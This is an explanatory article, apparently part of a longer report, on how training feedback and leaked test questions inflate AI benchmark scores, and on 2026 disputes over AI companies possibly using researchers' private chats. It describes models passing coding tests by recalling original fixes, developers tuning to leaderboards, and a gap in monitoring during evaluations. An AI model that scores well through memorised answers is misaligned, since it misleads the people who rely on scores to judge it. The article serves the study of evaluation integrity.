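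However, keeping only correct answers can narrow the range of problems in the training data. Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. If a developer keeps every correct answer, 90% of the new training data will come from easy problems. Yi and colleagues avoided a similar imbalance by keeping the same share of images for each digit, because otherwise the digits that were easiest to draw would have dominated. A developer can do the same by setting a quota for each type of problem.

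Most human contributors supply both kinds of judgement, in different amounts.

| Who chooses | Taste | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Tone, length, format and whether the answer suited them | Only what they can test, such as whether code runs |
| Students and their teachers | Which explanation a student prefers; part of an essay's mark | Answer keys, marked solutions and corrected errors |
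| Paid graders | Helpfulness, style and tone | Whether the answer followed instructions; simple facts |
| Domain experts | Presentation and matters on which experts differ | Facts, methods and errors in their field |

As with a thumbs-down, the record of a choice usually doesn't show whether the person was correcting an error or expressing a preference. A programmer who deletes a suggested edit may have found a bug or may dislike the variable names. Treating every deletion as a correction would teach the model one programmer's naming habits as if they were facts about code, but treating them all as matters of taste would discard evidence of bugs. Running the program's tests on the deleted edit would often show whether it had a bug.

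Treating user approval as proof of correctness can train a model on its failures. Kongsilp's shopping model, for example, learned from failed purchases because polite users had thanked it. A safer order is to check for correctness first and then let users choose among the answers that pass. Their choices can still make the model's answers more alike, but users can't choose an answer that the check has rejected.

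## How do these loops contaminate evaluations?

A test is a poor measure of a model that has already been trained on the answers. Test questions can enter training data through testers' chats, public posts, experts who write both tests and training tasks, and leaderboards that pass users' questions to developers.

The effect on a score is easy to calculate. If a model's true accuracy is *a*, a share *c* of the questions has leaked, and the model gets a share *m* of the leaked questions right, then

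reported score = (1 − c) × a + c × m.

Suppose a model would get 50% on unseen questions, but a fifth of the test has leaked into its training data and it answers 95% of that part correctly. Its reported score is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 95 = 59%, which would put it ahead of a model that has seen none of the test and gets 58%.

If a fraction c of the test items has leaked and a model answers those items with accuracy m, its score is inflated by c × (m − a), where a is its true accuracy. The same leak therefore distorts hard tests most. With c at 20% and m at 95%, it would add 17 points to the score of a model with a true accuracy of 10%, but only one point at 90%.

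### Benchmark questions in chat logs

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, many researchers tested it by pasting benchmark questions into the website. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 212 papers from the following months that had evaluated OpenAI's models. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the website, whose terms let OpenAI train on conversations. They exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI, including nearly all the examples in more than half of those benchmarks.

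OpenAI's policy excluded data sent through the API from training. The API opened to researchers in March 2023, but some researchers kept using the website because it was free. They could have opted out of having their data used for training, but Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any did.

These figures cover data OpenAI could have trained on, whether or not it did. They also include some guesses, because the reviewers assumed that a paper had used a whole dataset unless it said otherwise.

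A developer would have trouble removing such questions from its logs because testers surround them with instructions, shorten them or reword them to see whether the model can still answer. Some testers also include correct answers as examples for the model to follow, which gives the developer the question and the answer together.

Using the API avoids most of this today. But Anthropic and OpenAI may train on rated conversations even after a user opts out, so one thumbs-down on a wrong answer could still add a whole page of test questions to the training data.

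### SWE-bench Verified and public code

Programmers publish bug reports and fixes as part of their ordinary work, and these can become the questions and answers of a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified drew its 500 programming tasks from bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model received the report and the old code, and hidden tests checked its fix. The original fixes were on GitHub, where anyone could read them or collect them for training.

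OpenAI helped create the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different ways to get them to recall details. All three remembered some of the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID number, reproduced the corrected line of code and its line number.

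OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not in the instructions. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the web framework used in the task, had added this parameter around version 4.1. This knowledge is partly useful, since a human programmer who knew Django well might have remembered the parameter too, but it let the model pass a test that a better programmer who knew less about Django's history would have failed.

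Many of the tasks were also faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious problems, such as tests that rejected correct fixes, in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark). A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Near that limit, remembering the original fixes is one of the few ways left for a model to raise its score.

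OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which researchers at Scale AI had designed to resist contamination, according to Tessl's *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

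The best model's score of 80.3% is higher than the reviewers' findings would suggest. They judged 34.1% of the tasks broken, but in 9.4% the main fault was that the tests were too lax, which helps a model. That leaves about 25% of all tasks with faults that should mostly lower a model's score, so a model that passed everything else would get about 75%. The best model must have passed some tasks that the reviewers thought were unfairly hard. It may have guessed well, or it may have known the projects' later code. OpenAI's second audit looked for faulty tasks and doesn't establish which explanation is right.

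### Training on a leaderboard's questions

On Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking, and the questions are useful to anyone who wants to improve a model's rank. Developers that serve their own models to the site can collect every question those models receive.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Chatbot Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Old questions help developers prepare models for new ones because users repeat some of them. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% were asked again word for word in January.

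To test how Arena data affects a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
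|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and general knowledge did not improve. Singh and colleagues call this overfitting to the leaderboard.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, correctly replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions scored by an AI judge, with no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could gain as much on the live ranking. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard results closely track the live ranking, but this was observed in models that hadn't been trained in this way, and it might not hold after targeted training.

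MMLU is also a weak control. Practice at answering chat questions could make a model more helpful to chat users everywhere without improving its knowledge of the subjects MMLU tests, such as chemistry. A better experiment would have tested the three copies on chat questions from another service. If they had improved there too, the Arena data would have been good training data, and the complaint would be mostly about which companies get it. The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about its share of the data.

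Developers can also gain from Arena's leaderboard without training on its data, by testing many variants privately and publishing only the best score. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good models each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Arena estimates the actual advantage at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks as new votes arrive. An 11-point lead is small, equivalent to winning 51.6% of head-to-head comparisons. But Willison, an independent commentator, objected that Arena's first response avoided the main issue, that companies could test dozens of models and withhold the weaker scores. Arena has since promised to mark some scores as provisional until they receive 2,000 new votes.

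### Why text matching misses most leaks

Developers usually look for contamination by searching their training data for strings of text from the test, which catches copied questions but not rewritten ones. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

For example, a test might ask, "A tank holds 240 litres and drains at 8 litres a minute. How long until it is empty?" while the training data contains, "Priya has 240 stickers and gives away 8 a day. When will she run out?" The questions share almost no wording, but a model that has learned one can answer the other. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that pieces of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data can also point to an answer even after a developer has deleted the question.

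In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common such rewritten questions are in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They converted questions and training examples into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, selected the closest pairs, and had a language model judge whether learning the training example would be enough to solve the question.

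Researchers found at least one such match for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The best standard filter would have removed only 6.5% of the matching pairs. The MBPP result is less alarming because many of the exercises are routine. For example, any large collection of code will include a function that flattens a nested list.

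The search also found plain copies. Olmo's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, a set of logic puzzles, even though the Olmo team had filtered its data. The team has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the copies only because Olmo's data is public, so the finding doesn't show that Olmo is more contaminated than closed models.

Without access to the training data, outsiders have to look for signs in the model's behaviour. A model that can recite a test question has seen it, but a model can also benefit from questions it can't recite. A sudden jump in scores is suspicious but proves little. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on three copies of six tests averaged 53.3% on them, compared with 42.5% for one trained on a similar amount of clean data. But a third version of the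 model, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, higher than the contaminated one.

### When a leak helps with other questions

Another common check is to compare a model's scores on leaked questions with its scores on the rest of the test. If the scores are equal, the leak seems harmless. Spiesberger and colleagues show why this check can fail. They split three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of the questions in one half, and tested it on the original questions in both. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers for training. The last column shows scores on a related test that they did not train on.

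| Benchmark | Before | After, rewritten half | After, other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3% → 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by 20 points on questions whose rewritten versions it had never seen. A developer who discovered the leak and deleted the affected half of the test would still report 86%. The formula at the start of this section holds accuracy on the other questions at 66%, so it would give a score of about 76% and account for only half of the inflation.

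In a more realistic test, each leaked question had four rewritten versions among 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers had estimated for MBPP. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained on clean data. The rate is realistic for a single question, but together the rewritten questions made up 5% of the training data, which is a lot for one benchmark.

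The MuSR gain looks like skill at one kind of puzzle, since the score on the related test barely changed. However, Olmo scores close to chance on that test, so the test could have missed a real improvement. For MBPP, by contrast, training on rewritten exercises also raised the score on the related test, a separate set of Python problems, by almost 12 points, so the model seems to have learned some programming.

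### When experts write tasks that resemble the test

Training-data companies now also make benchmarks. Scale AI's researchers built SWE-bench Pro, and Mercor publishes a family of benchmarks called APEX. Mercor keeps some APEX questions private so developers can't copy them. But a banker who has written test questions about company valuations knows what earns points, and may write training tasks on the same subject the following month. She could draw on that knowledge without reusing a sentence. It is unknown whether this has raised any model's APEX score.

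A developer can get the same result deliberately by finding out what a test covers and commissioning thousands of similar tasks. No test questions leak, so filters would not flag the data. Researchers sometimes call this "training on the test task."

Training a model on the kind of work a test covers is legitimate if the test is a fair sample of the work the model will do. A law firm that wants a model to review contracts should want the developer to have trained it on contracts, as long as the test uses new ones. Problems arise when people treat the score as evidence about anything other than that work.

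Suppose a model scores 40% on a contract test and 40% on other legal work. The developer buys 5,000 contract tasks and trains the model on them, and the scores rise to 70% and 45%. The 70% is accurate for contracts, but a firm that used it to predict the model's performance on other legal work, such as trial preparation, would overestimate by 25 points. Before the training, the contract score would have predicted that performance correctly.

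Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting a second test from the same field that the model already does well above chance on. If only the targeted test's score rises, the gain is probably narrow. This works as long as developers don't start buying tasks for the second test too.

A developer that trained on every common task would have a useful model even if each gain was narrow and the model generalised poorly. It is hard to know how close any developer is to that. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of occupational tasks and estimated that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The figure is somewhat too high because Mercor left out tests that models had nearly mastered and limited how many it included for each job family. Mercor also has a commercial interest in finding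 gaps. But even if the true figure were 70%, scores on today's benchmarks would provide little direct evidence of how well models do most work.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a record score on the benchmark. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of the solutions.

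OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It has access to all 300 problem statements and to the solutions for all but 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, but it was free to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and many didn't know. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

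Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Nobody has shown that it broke this agreement. But a developer with access to a test can benefit without training on it, for example by choosing the version of a model that scores best, or by seeing which topics the model fails and buying training problems on those topics.

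The 50 reserved problems offer less protection than they seem to. They protect well against the crudest form of cheating, but that was probably never the most likely form. If a model gets about 25% right, chance could easily produce a 13-point gap between its scores on the 50 problems and the other 250, so only a large leak would show. Training on similar problems would raise both scores and leave no gap. OpenAI could also have hired mathematicians to solve the 50, since it has the problem statements.

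### What the defences cost

Each way of protecting a test stops some kinds of leak and makes the test more expensive or less informative.

| Defence | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Copying from public pages | Outsiders must trust the owner and can't look for errors |
| No-retention agreement | Training on questions that testers type in | The strongest models may not be available |
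| Encrypted answers | Copying solutions before the test | Each question works only once |
| Dated questions | Copies in data collected before the question appeared | Constant replacement |
| Fresh human grading | Exploiting a fixed answer key or an AI judge | Many days of experts' time |
| Unsolved problems | Copying a known answer | Few suitable problems, and very low scores |

Keeping benchmark problems private can hide errors in them. In June 2026, Epoch AI updated FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of its problems. All but 12 of the 338 problems are private, so very few outsiders could have spotted those errors earlier.

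In the best-known trial of encryption, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own unfinished research in *First Proof* in February 2026. They posted encrypted answers and unlocked them about a week later. They had already tried the questions on commercial chatbots with training on their chats switched off, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30 days. The team estimates that a typical mathematician could produce only a few such questions a year.

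For the next set of questions, the organisers used a service through which the AI companies would retain nothing. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the strongest model they later tested, wasn't available on those terms, so they couldn't check in advance whether it could answer the questions easily. They also barred question writers from working for AI companies between March and September 2026. This is the most direct defence against experts writing for both evaluations and AI companies, though it rules out some of the people best able to write hard questions.

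Despite these precautions, not every question was wholly new. One resembled a theorem that Richard Schwartz, who wrote the question, had already published. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof, and several answers used his terminology and labels without citing him. Adapting a known proof is real mathematical work, but it shows much less about a model's ability to find a new one.

In the project's third round, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36, and a system that called it many times solved nine for $1,888, according to First Proof (2026). Grading cost far more than running the model. Thirty experts met for two days, which would come to about $48,000 at $100 an hour.

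A score of seven out of ten is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. OpenAI's model had solved five in June, but the October questions were new and may have been easier. The organisers can't check this by reusing the June questions, because those questions are now public.

Questions drawn from papers published after a model's training data ends are much cheaper to produce. Abouzaid and colleagues describe one example, RealMath, which collects theorems from such papers automatically. It uses only results with a short numerical or symbolic answer, which lets computers grade the answers but favours fields such as probability. The method also needs a firm date on which training stopped. This is a problem for a model like Cursor's, which the company can update every five hours, because a new question may be in the training data a week later.

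Benchmarks made of unsolved problems have no known answers to hide. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and used a proof checker to verify any solution. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and four other models solved none. The benchmark can detect a breakthrough, but it can't yet rank those four models. Some contamination is still possible, since published papers may already contain most of a solution.

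## Did researchers' private chats feed AI discoveries?

Unsolved problems have no published answers for a model to learn, but a researcher may have typed most of an answer into a chatbot. In autumn 2026, two mathematicians and a biologist asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic had used unpublished work from their chats before announcing similar results as AI discoveries. Nobody has produced evidence that either company did. Both denied it, but outsiders can't check most of what they said.

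### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. The official problem has four versions. Solving A or B requires a proof that flows stay smooth, while solving C or D requires a proof that a fluid under a smooth outside force can blow up.

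Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on related problems for about a year in what Buckmaster describes as a personal collaboration. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and put their drafts into Codex throughout. Their breakthrough was a blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Buckmaster's account and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

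| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a blowup for Euler with a smooth force |
| August 22 | A proof checker verifies it |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI staff hear that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and set the new model to work on all the open ones |
| September 5 | OpenAI's agents prove the Navier–Stokes blowup after about 88 hours |
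| September 6 | OpenAI tells Buckmaster about its proof |
| September 7 | Buckmaster and Alpöge publish, shortly before midnight |
| September 8 | OpenAI publishes |

The two sides agree that word of the pair's work prompted OpenAI's effort, but they disagree about what else reached the company. OpenAI says it acted on a rumour that it later connected to the pair.

Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had access to the pair's Codex sessions and whether the company had trained it on them. By his account, staff told him the model did not look up user data, but they did not answer when he asked again about training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

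His criticism became sharper after OpenAI published its dates. He noted that the new model's training had started after the pair's breakthrough, and asked whether it was ethical "to use customer's data to try to scoop their customer" (quoted in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, a collection of public posts about the dispute).

The authorship dispute is a separate matter, and neither side's account of the calls about it shows where the proof came from. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author because Alpöge works at Anthropic. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work, and was discussing who could write up OpenAI's proof. He apologised for asking why anyone would risk their career over such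 accusations.

### What OpenAI ruled out

In its first answer, OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before publication. On training, it said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

The next day, September 9, OpenAI told the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system, "including training". That period began around July 9 and includes the August breakthrough. If the statement is correct, the most valuable drafts did not influence the system.

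The statement leaves out earlier prompts and mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, not Alpöge's. Progress was slow for most of the year, but before the August breakthrough the pair had obtained a blowup with a smooth force for a simpler fluid model. Some of that work may predate July. It would not have contained the solution but might have pointed towards it.

OpenAI did not explain why its position changed from "cannot rule out" to "impossible" in a day. It may have checked the account's settings, or found that its training data included no chats from after a certain date. Such a cut-off would also answer Buckmaster's point about August 28, because a company can start training in late August on data collected months earlier.

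### Non-sofic groups

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, raised a similar question about a result OpenAI announced in August. Its Astra model had proved that a non-sofic group exists, which settled a 27-year-old problem. A group is a collection of symmetries with a rule for combining them. It is sofic if reshufflings of finite sets can approximate it as closely as we like.

Thom and his collaborator Gábor Kun thought the key steps closely matched an approach they were developing, which Thom says was not the mainstream one. They had spent months discussing unpublished details with ChatGPT. According to 新智元's *OpenAI再爆惊天丑闻，窃走20年成果，顶级数学家怒了* (2026), Thom emailed Bubeck and another OpenAI researcher, Mark Sellke, to ask whether the conversations had become training data and whether the model could look them up while it worked. Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened.

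Thom objected that such a short answer did not distinguish training from lookup. Sellke may well have meant to deny both, but he gave no dates or records to support the denial. Thom had switched off training on June 29, but he pointed out that this did not show whether his earlier chats had been used.

新智元 refers to theft in its headline and says Thom accused Astra of plagiarism, but he asked more careful questions in his email. A resemblance between two proofs isn't enough to answer them. Thom has worked in the field for more than 20 years, so a model could have learned much of his approach from published papers. Other mathematicians had already complained that OpenAI's August announcement gave too little credit to published work, a complaint that doesn't depend on anyone's chats.

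### The CRISPR-like enzyme system

On September 23, Anthropic said Claude had discovered an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026)). Claude had found repeated DNA sequences near some of the genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind modern gene editing.

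*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as his group's unpublished work. The group had studied related enzymes since 2022 and had shared unpublished material with Claude.

Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. Zhang (2026) reports in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily that he could not tell whether his group's work had influenced the result and had no proof that Anthropic had used it. He thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists had guided the search more than the company suggested.

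Anthropic replied that it had not known of any research describing the same finding, and that Claude's own contribution was to recognise that the enzymes belonged to a larger system. It also said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team could not access them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

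The statement about training is puzzling because Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists chats from users who allow it among the training data. The company may have meant only the model that ran this search, or only accounts like the Copenhagen group's. The denial would have been much more useful if the company had named the model and said whether the group's chats were eligible for training.

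### How private work could reach a model's result

A model could learn an idea from a text in its training data even if it never repeats the text. For example, if a draft shows that a certain rescaling keeps the outside force smooth, a model trained on the draft might try this rescaling more often on similar problems. Removing the author's name would not prevent this because, as Thom says, it leaves the mathematical idea intact.

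Lookup is a different risk, because an agent would need access to the draft while it worked. TNW reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, denied that people or AI systems had searched user data to solve the problem. His colleague Noam Brown said that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access, though OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the web. Brown also said that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations. That gap in monitoring is a reason to want the agents' logs, but it doesn't show that the agents read anyone's chats.

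Staff can also learn what researchers are working on without reading a particular person's drafts. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics to see which activities they used AI for and how they developed research questions. A similar analysis could count how many people were asking about each open problem.

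There is no sign that OpenAI chose Navier–Stokes this way, and it had little need to, since the problem is famous. Such counts would be more informative for an obscure subject. If five specialists suddenly started asking about the same little-known enzyme, a company could guess that it was worth studying.

Rumour is the only one of these channels that both sides agree played a part, and opting out of training gives no protection against it. News that someone has solved a problem suggests that current methods are good enough, which makes an expensive attempt more attractive. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) compares this with computer security, where word of an unpatched flaw can be enough for someone to send AI agents looking for it.

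It is less clear how much this rumour revealed about the method. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI tried to trace it and found that none of the people spreading it at OpenAI could point to a source outside the company. He later heard that in the original version Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", which presumably meant that flows stay smooth. OpenAI's agents proved the opposite.

Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, called it unfair to suggest that OpenAI had trained on the pair's chats, but wrote that it had followed a path based partly on rumours of a strategy. OpenAI says it gave all four versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. It should be possible to check from the logs whether OpenAI favoured the versions with an outside force before its agents had made any progress on them.

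### The same proof twice

Researchers can also reach the same result without a leak. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that two teams submitted papers on the problem three hours apart in July 2026. One paper was by Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, and the other was by Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at two University of California campuses.

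Both papers show, without extra assumptions, that an efficient form of "unclonable" encryption exists. With this encryption, a thief can't turn an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read once the key is known. Both teams credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas.

Ragavan had the model work in two-hour stretches and redirected it when needed, while Ananth and Sahai used a system from UCLA that helps models propose and criticise solutions. The teams worked separately, but Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same institute earlier that month. Working on the same question with the same model was enough for the teams to produce proofs at nearly the same time.

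Both Navier–Stokes teams also built heavily on the same published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who by 2023 had proved a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough outside force. The remaining step was to make the force smooth.

Buckmaster argued that almost nobody else was pursuing this route, and that a model would not arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. That is a good argument about one chatbot conversation, but OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying this route, about ten would try it on average.

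Accounts also differ on how similar the proofs are. According to Scientific American, Bubeck said that OpenAI's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026). Alpöge's first impression was that OpenAI's proof looked more like another Euler proof the pair had than the one they published.

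A match between an AI's proof and a researcher's unpublished draft is weak evidence that the company trained on the draft if a match would often occur anyway. Suppose the initial chance that the company trained on it is 5%, and that doing so would produce a matching proof 90% of the time. If a match would otherwise occur only 5% of the time, finding one raises that chance to 49%. If a match would otherwise occur 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 7%. These numbers are invented, but shared papers and shared models make matches more likely even without a leak, which pushes real cases towards the lower figure.

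A match can also arise because a model influenced the draft. Buckmaster and Alpöge used GPT-5.6 Sol, so some ideas in their drafts may have come from an OpenAI model. A later OpenAI model could produce the same ideas without ever training on the drafts.

### What could settle a case

A correct proof doesn't show who supplied its decisive idea. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about Navier–Stokes, where a proof checker has verified the mathematics but can't show where it came from. Other evidence could, but companies hold most of it.

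| Evidence | What it could show | Who could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Account type and settings | Whether the chats were eligible for training | The researcher and the company |
| Cut-off date for user data | That later drafts did not enter training | The company |
| Training records, with an outside audit | Whether a particular draft was in the data | The company and its auditor |
| Agents' logs | What the agents read and how they found the key step | The company |
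| Retraining without the chats | Whether the chats made a difference | The company |
| A false detail planted in a draft | That the draft reached the model, if the model repeats it | The researcher |

A training-data cut-off date earlier than the chats is the easiest way to show that a company's model didn't learn from them, but it has to apply to every stage of training. Even if the pretraining data excludes the chats, the model may still learn from them in later training, or from synthetic problems that another model generated from them.

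Training records can be hard to use because companies separate chats from users' accounts. An auditor could instead search for distinctive formulas from the draft, but would miss the idea if a model had rewritten it, just as text searches miss rewritten benchmark questions.

The most direct test would be to retrain the model without the chats and see whether it could still solve the problem. A single attempt with each version would prove little, because a long search can succeed or fail by luck.

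If the model trained on the chats solved the problem in 50% of attempts and the one trained without them in 30%, detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 90 attempts with each model. Bubeck put the computing cost of OpenAI's effort at several million dollars. At $3 million an attempt, the test would cost over $500 million, plus the cost of retraining. It would be much cheaper to give both models the argument up to the decisive step and count how often each finds that step.

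Outsiders can't run either version, because they have neither the training data nor the unreleased model. If they had the model, they could test whether it predicted the private draft unusually well. But models also predict their own writing well, so a model could do the same with a draft it had never been trained on if an earlier model had helped write it.

Planting a false detail avoids some of this difficulty. A researcher could include an invented lemma with an odd name in a draft and later ask new models about it. A model that described the lemma correctly would almost certainly have learned it from the draft or a copy of it. If the model couldn't describe it, the researcher would learn much less, since a model can retain a method from its training data without retaining the names used there.

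Companies could do this on a larger scale. Willison asks how likely it is that his work on a hard problem would help a later model solve it for someone else. A developer could estimate that likelihood by planting invented results in test conversations, processing the conversations like ordinary chats, and measuring how often the next model used the results. The rate for a type of conversation couldn't settle a particular dispute, but researchers could use it to judge how much risk they were taking.

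### How researchers and companies have responded

Some researchers now share less with chatbots. Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at the University of Münster, uses AI only to check code and first replaces variable and parameter names with generic labels, according to Zhang. Samuel Mehr's laboratory at the University of Auckland forbids students from uploading protected information to commercial models. Changing labels can hide an experiment's subject, but a mathematician who wants help with a proof has to reveal the idea.

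Researchers can't fully protect their work by being careful themselves, because other people handle it too. A reviewer might paste a confidential grant application into a chatbot, even though funders including the Wellcome Trust have banned this. David Krueger, founder of the nonprofit Evitable, warns that even avoiding AI systems entirely may not keep research secure.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution, thinks scientists should expect AI to beat them to results anyway, because increasingly capable models can find them using published knowledge alone. If he is right, stricter data rules would make disputes easier to resolve but would not prevent many of them.

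The mathematician Terence Tao is more worried that researchers will stop sharing ideas with each other. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that even a rumour can now trigger a massive AI effort, and that people may have an incentive to keep promising research directions to themselves. Such secrecy could slow research more than avoiding chatbots would, since colleagues often supply the criticism and ideas that make a project work.

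OpenAI's responses have dealt mainly with credit. The company recognised Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority on the forced Euler problem and said it did not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. In October, it gave three new results to expert "shepherds" to complete (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*). Experts in a field can identify earlier published work that a model relied on, but they can't tell whether its training data included a private draft unless the company gives them access to the records.
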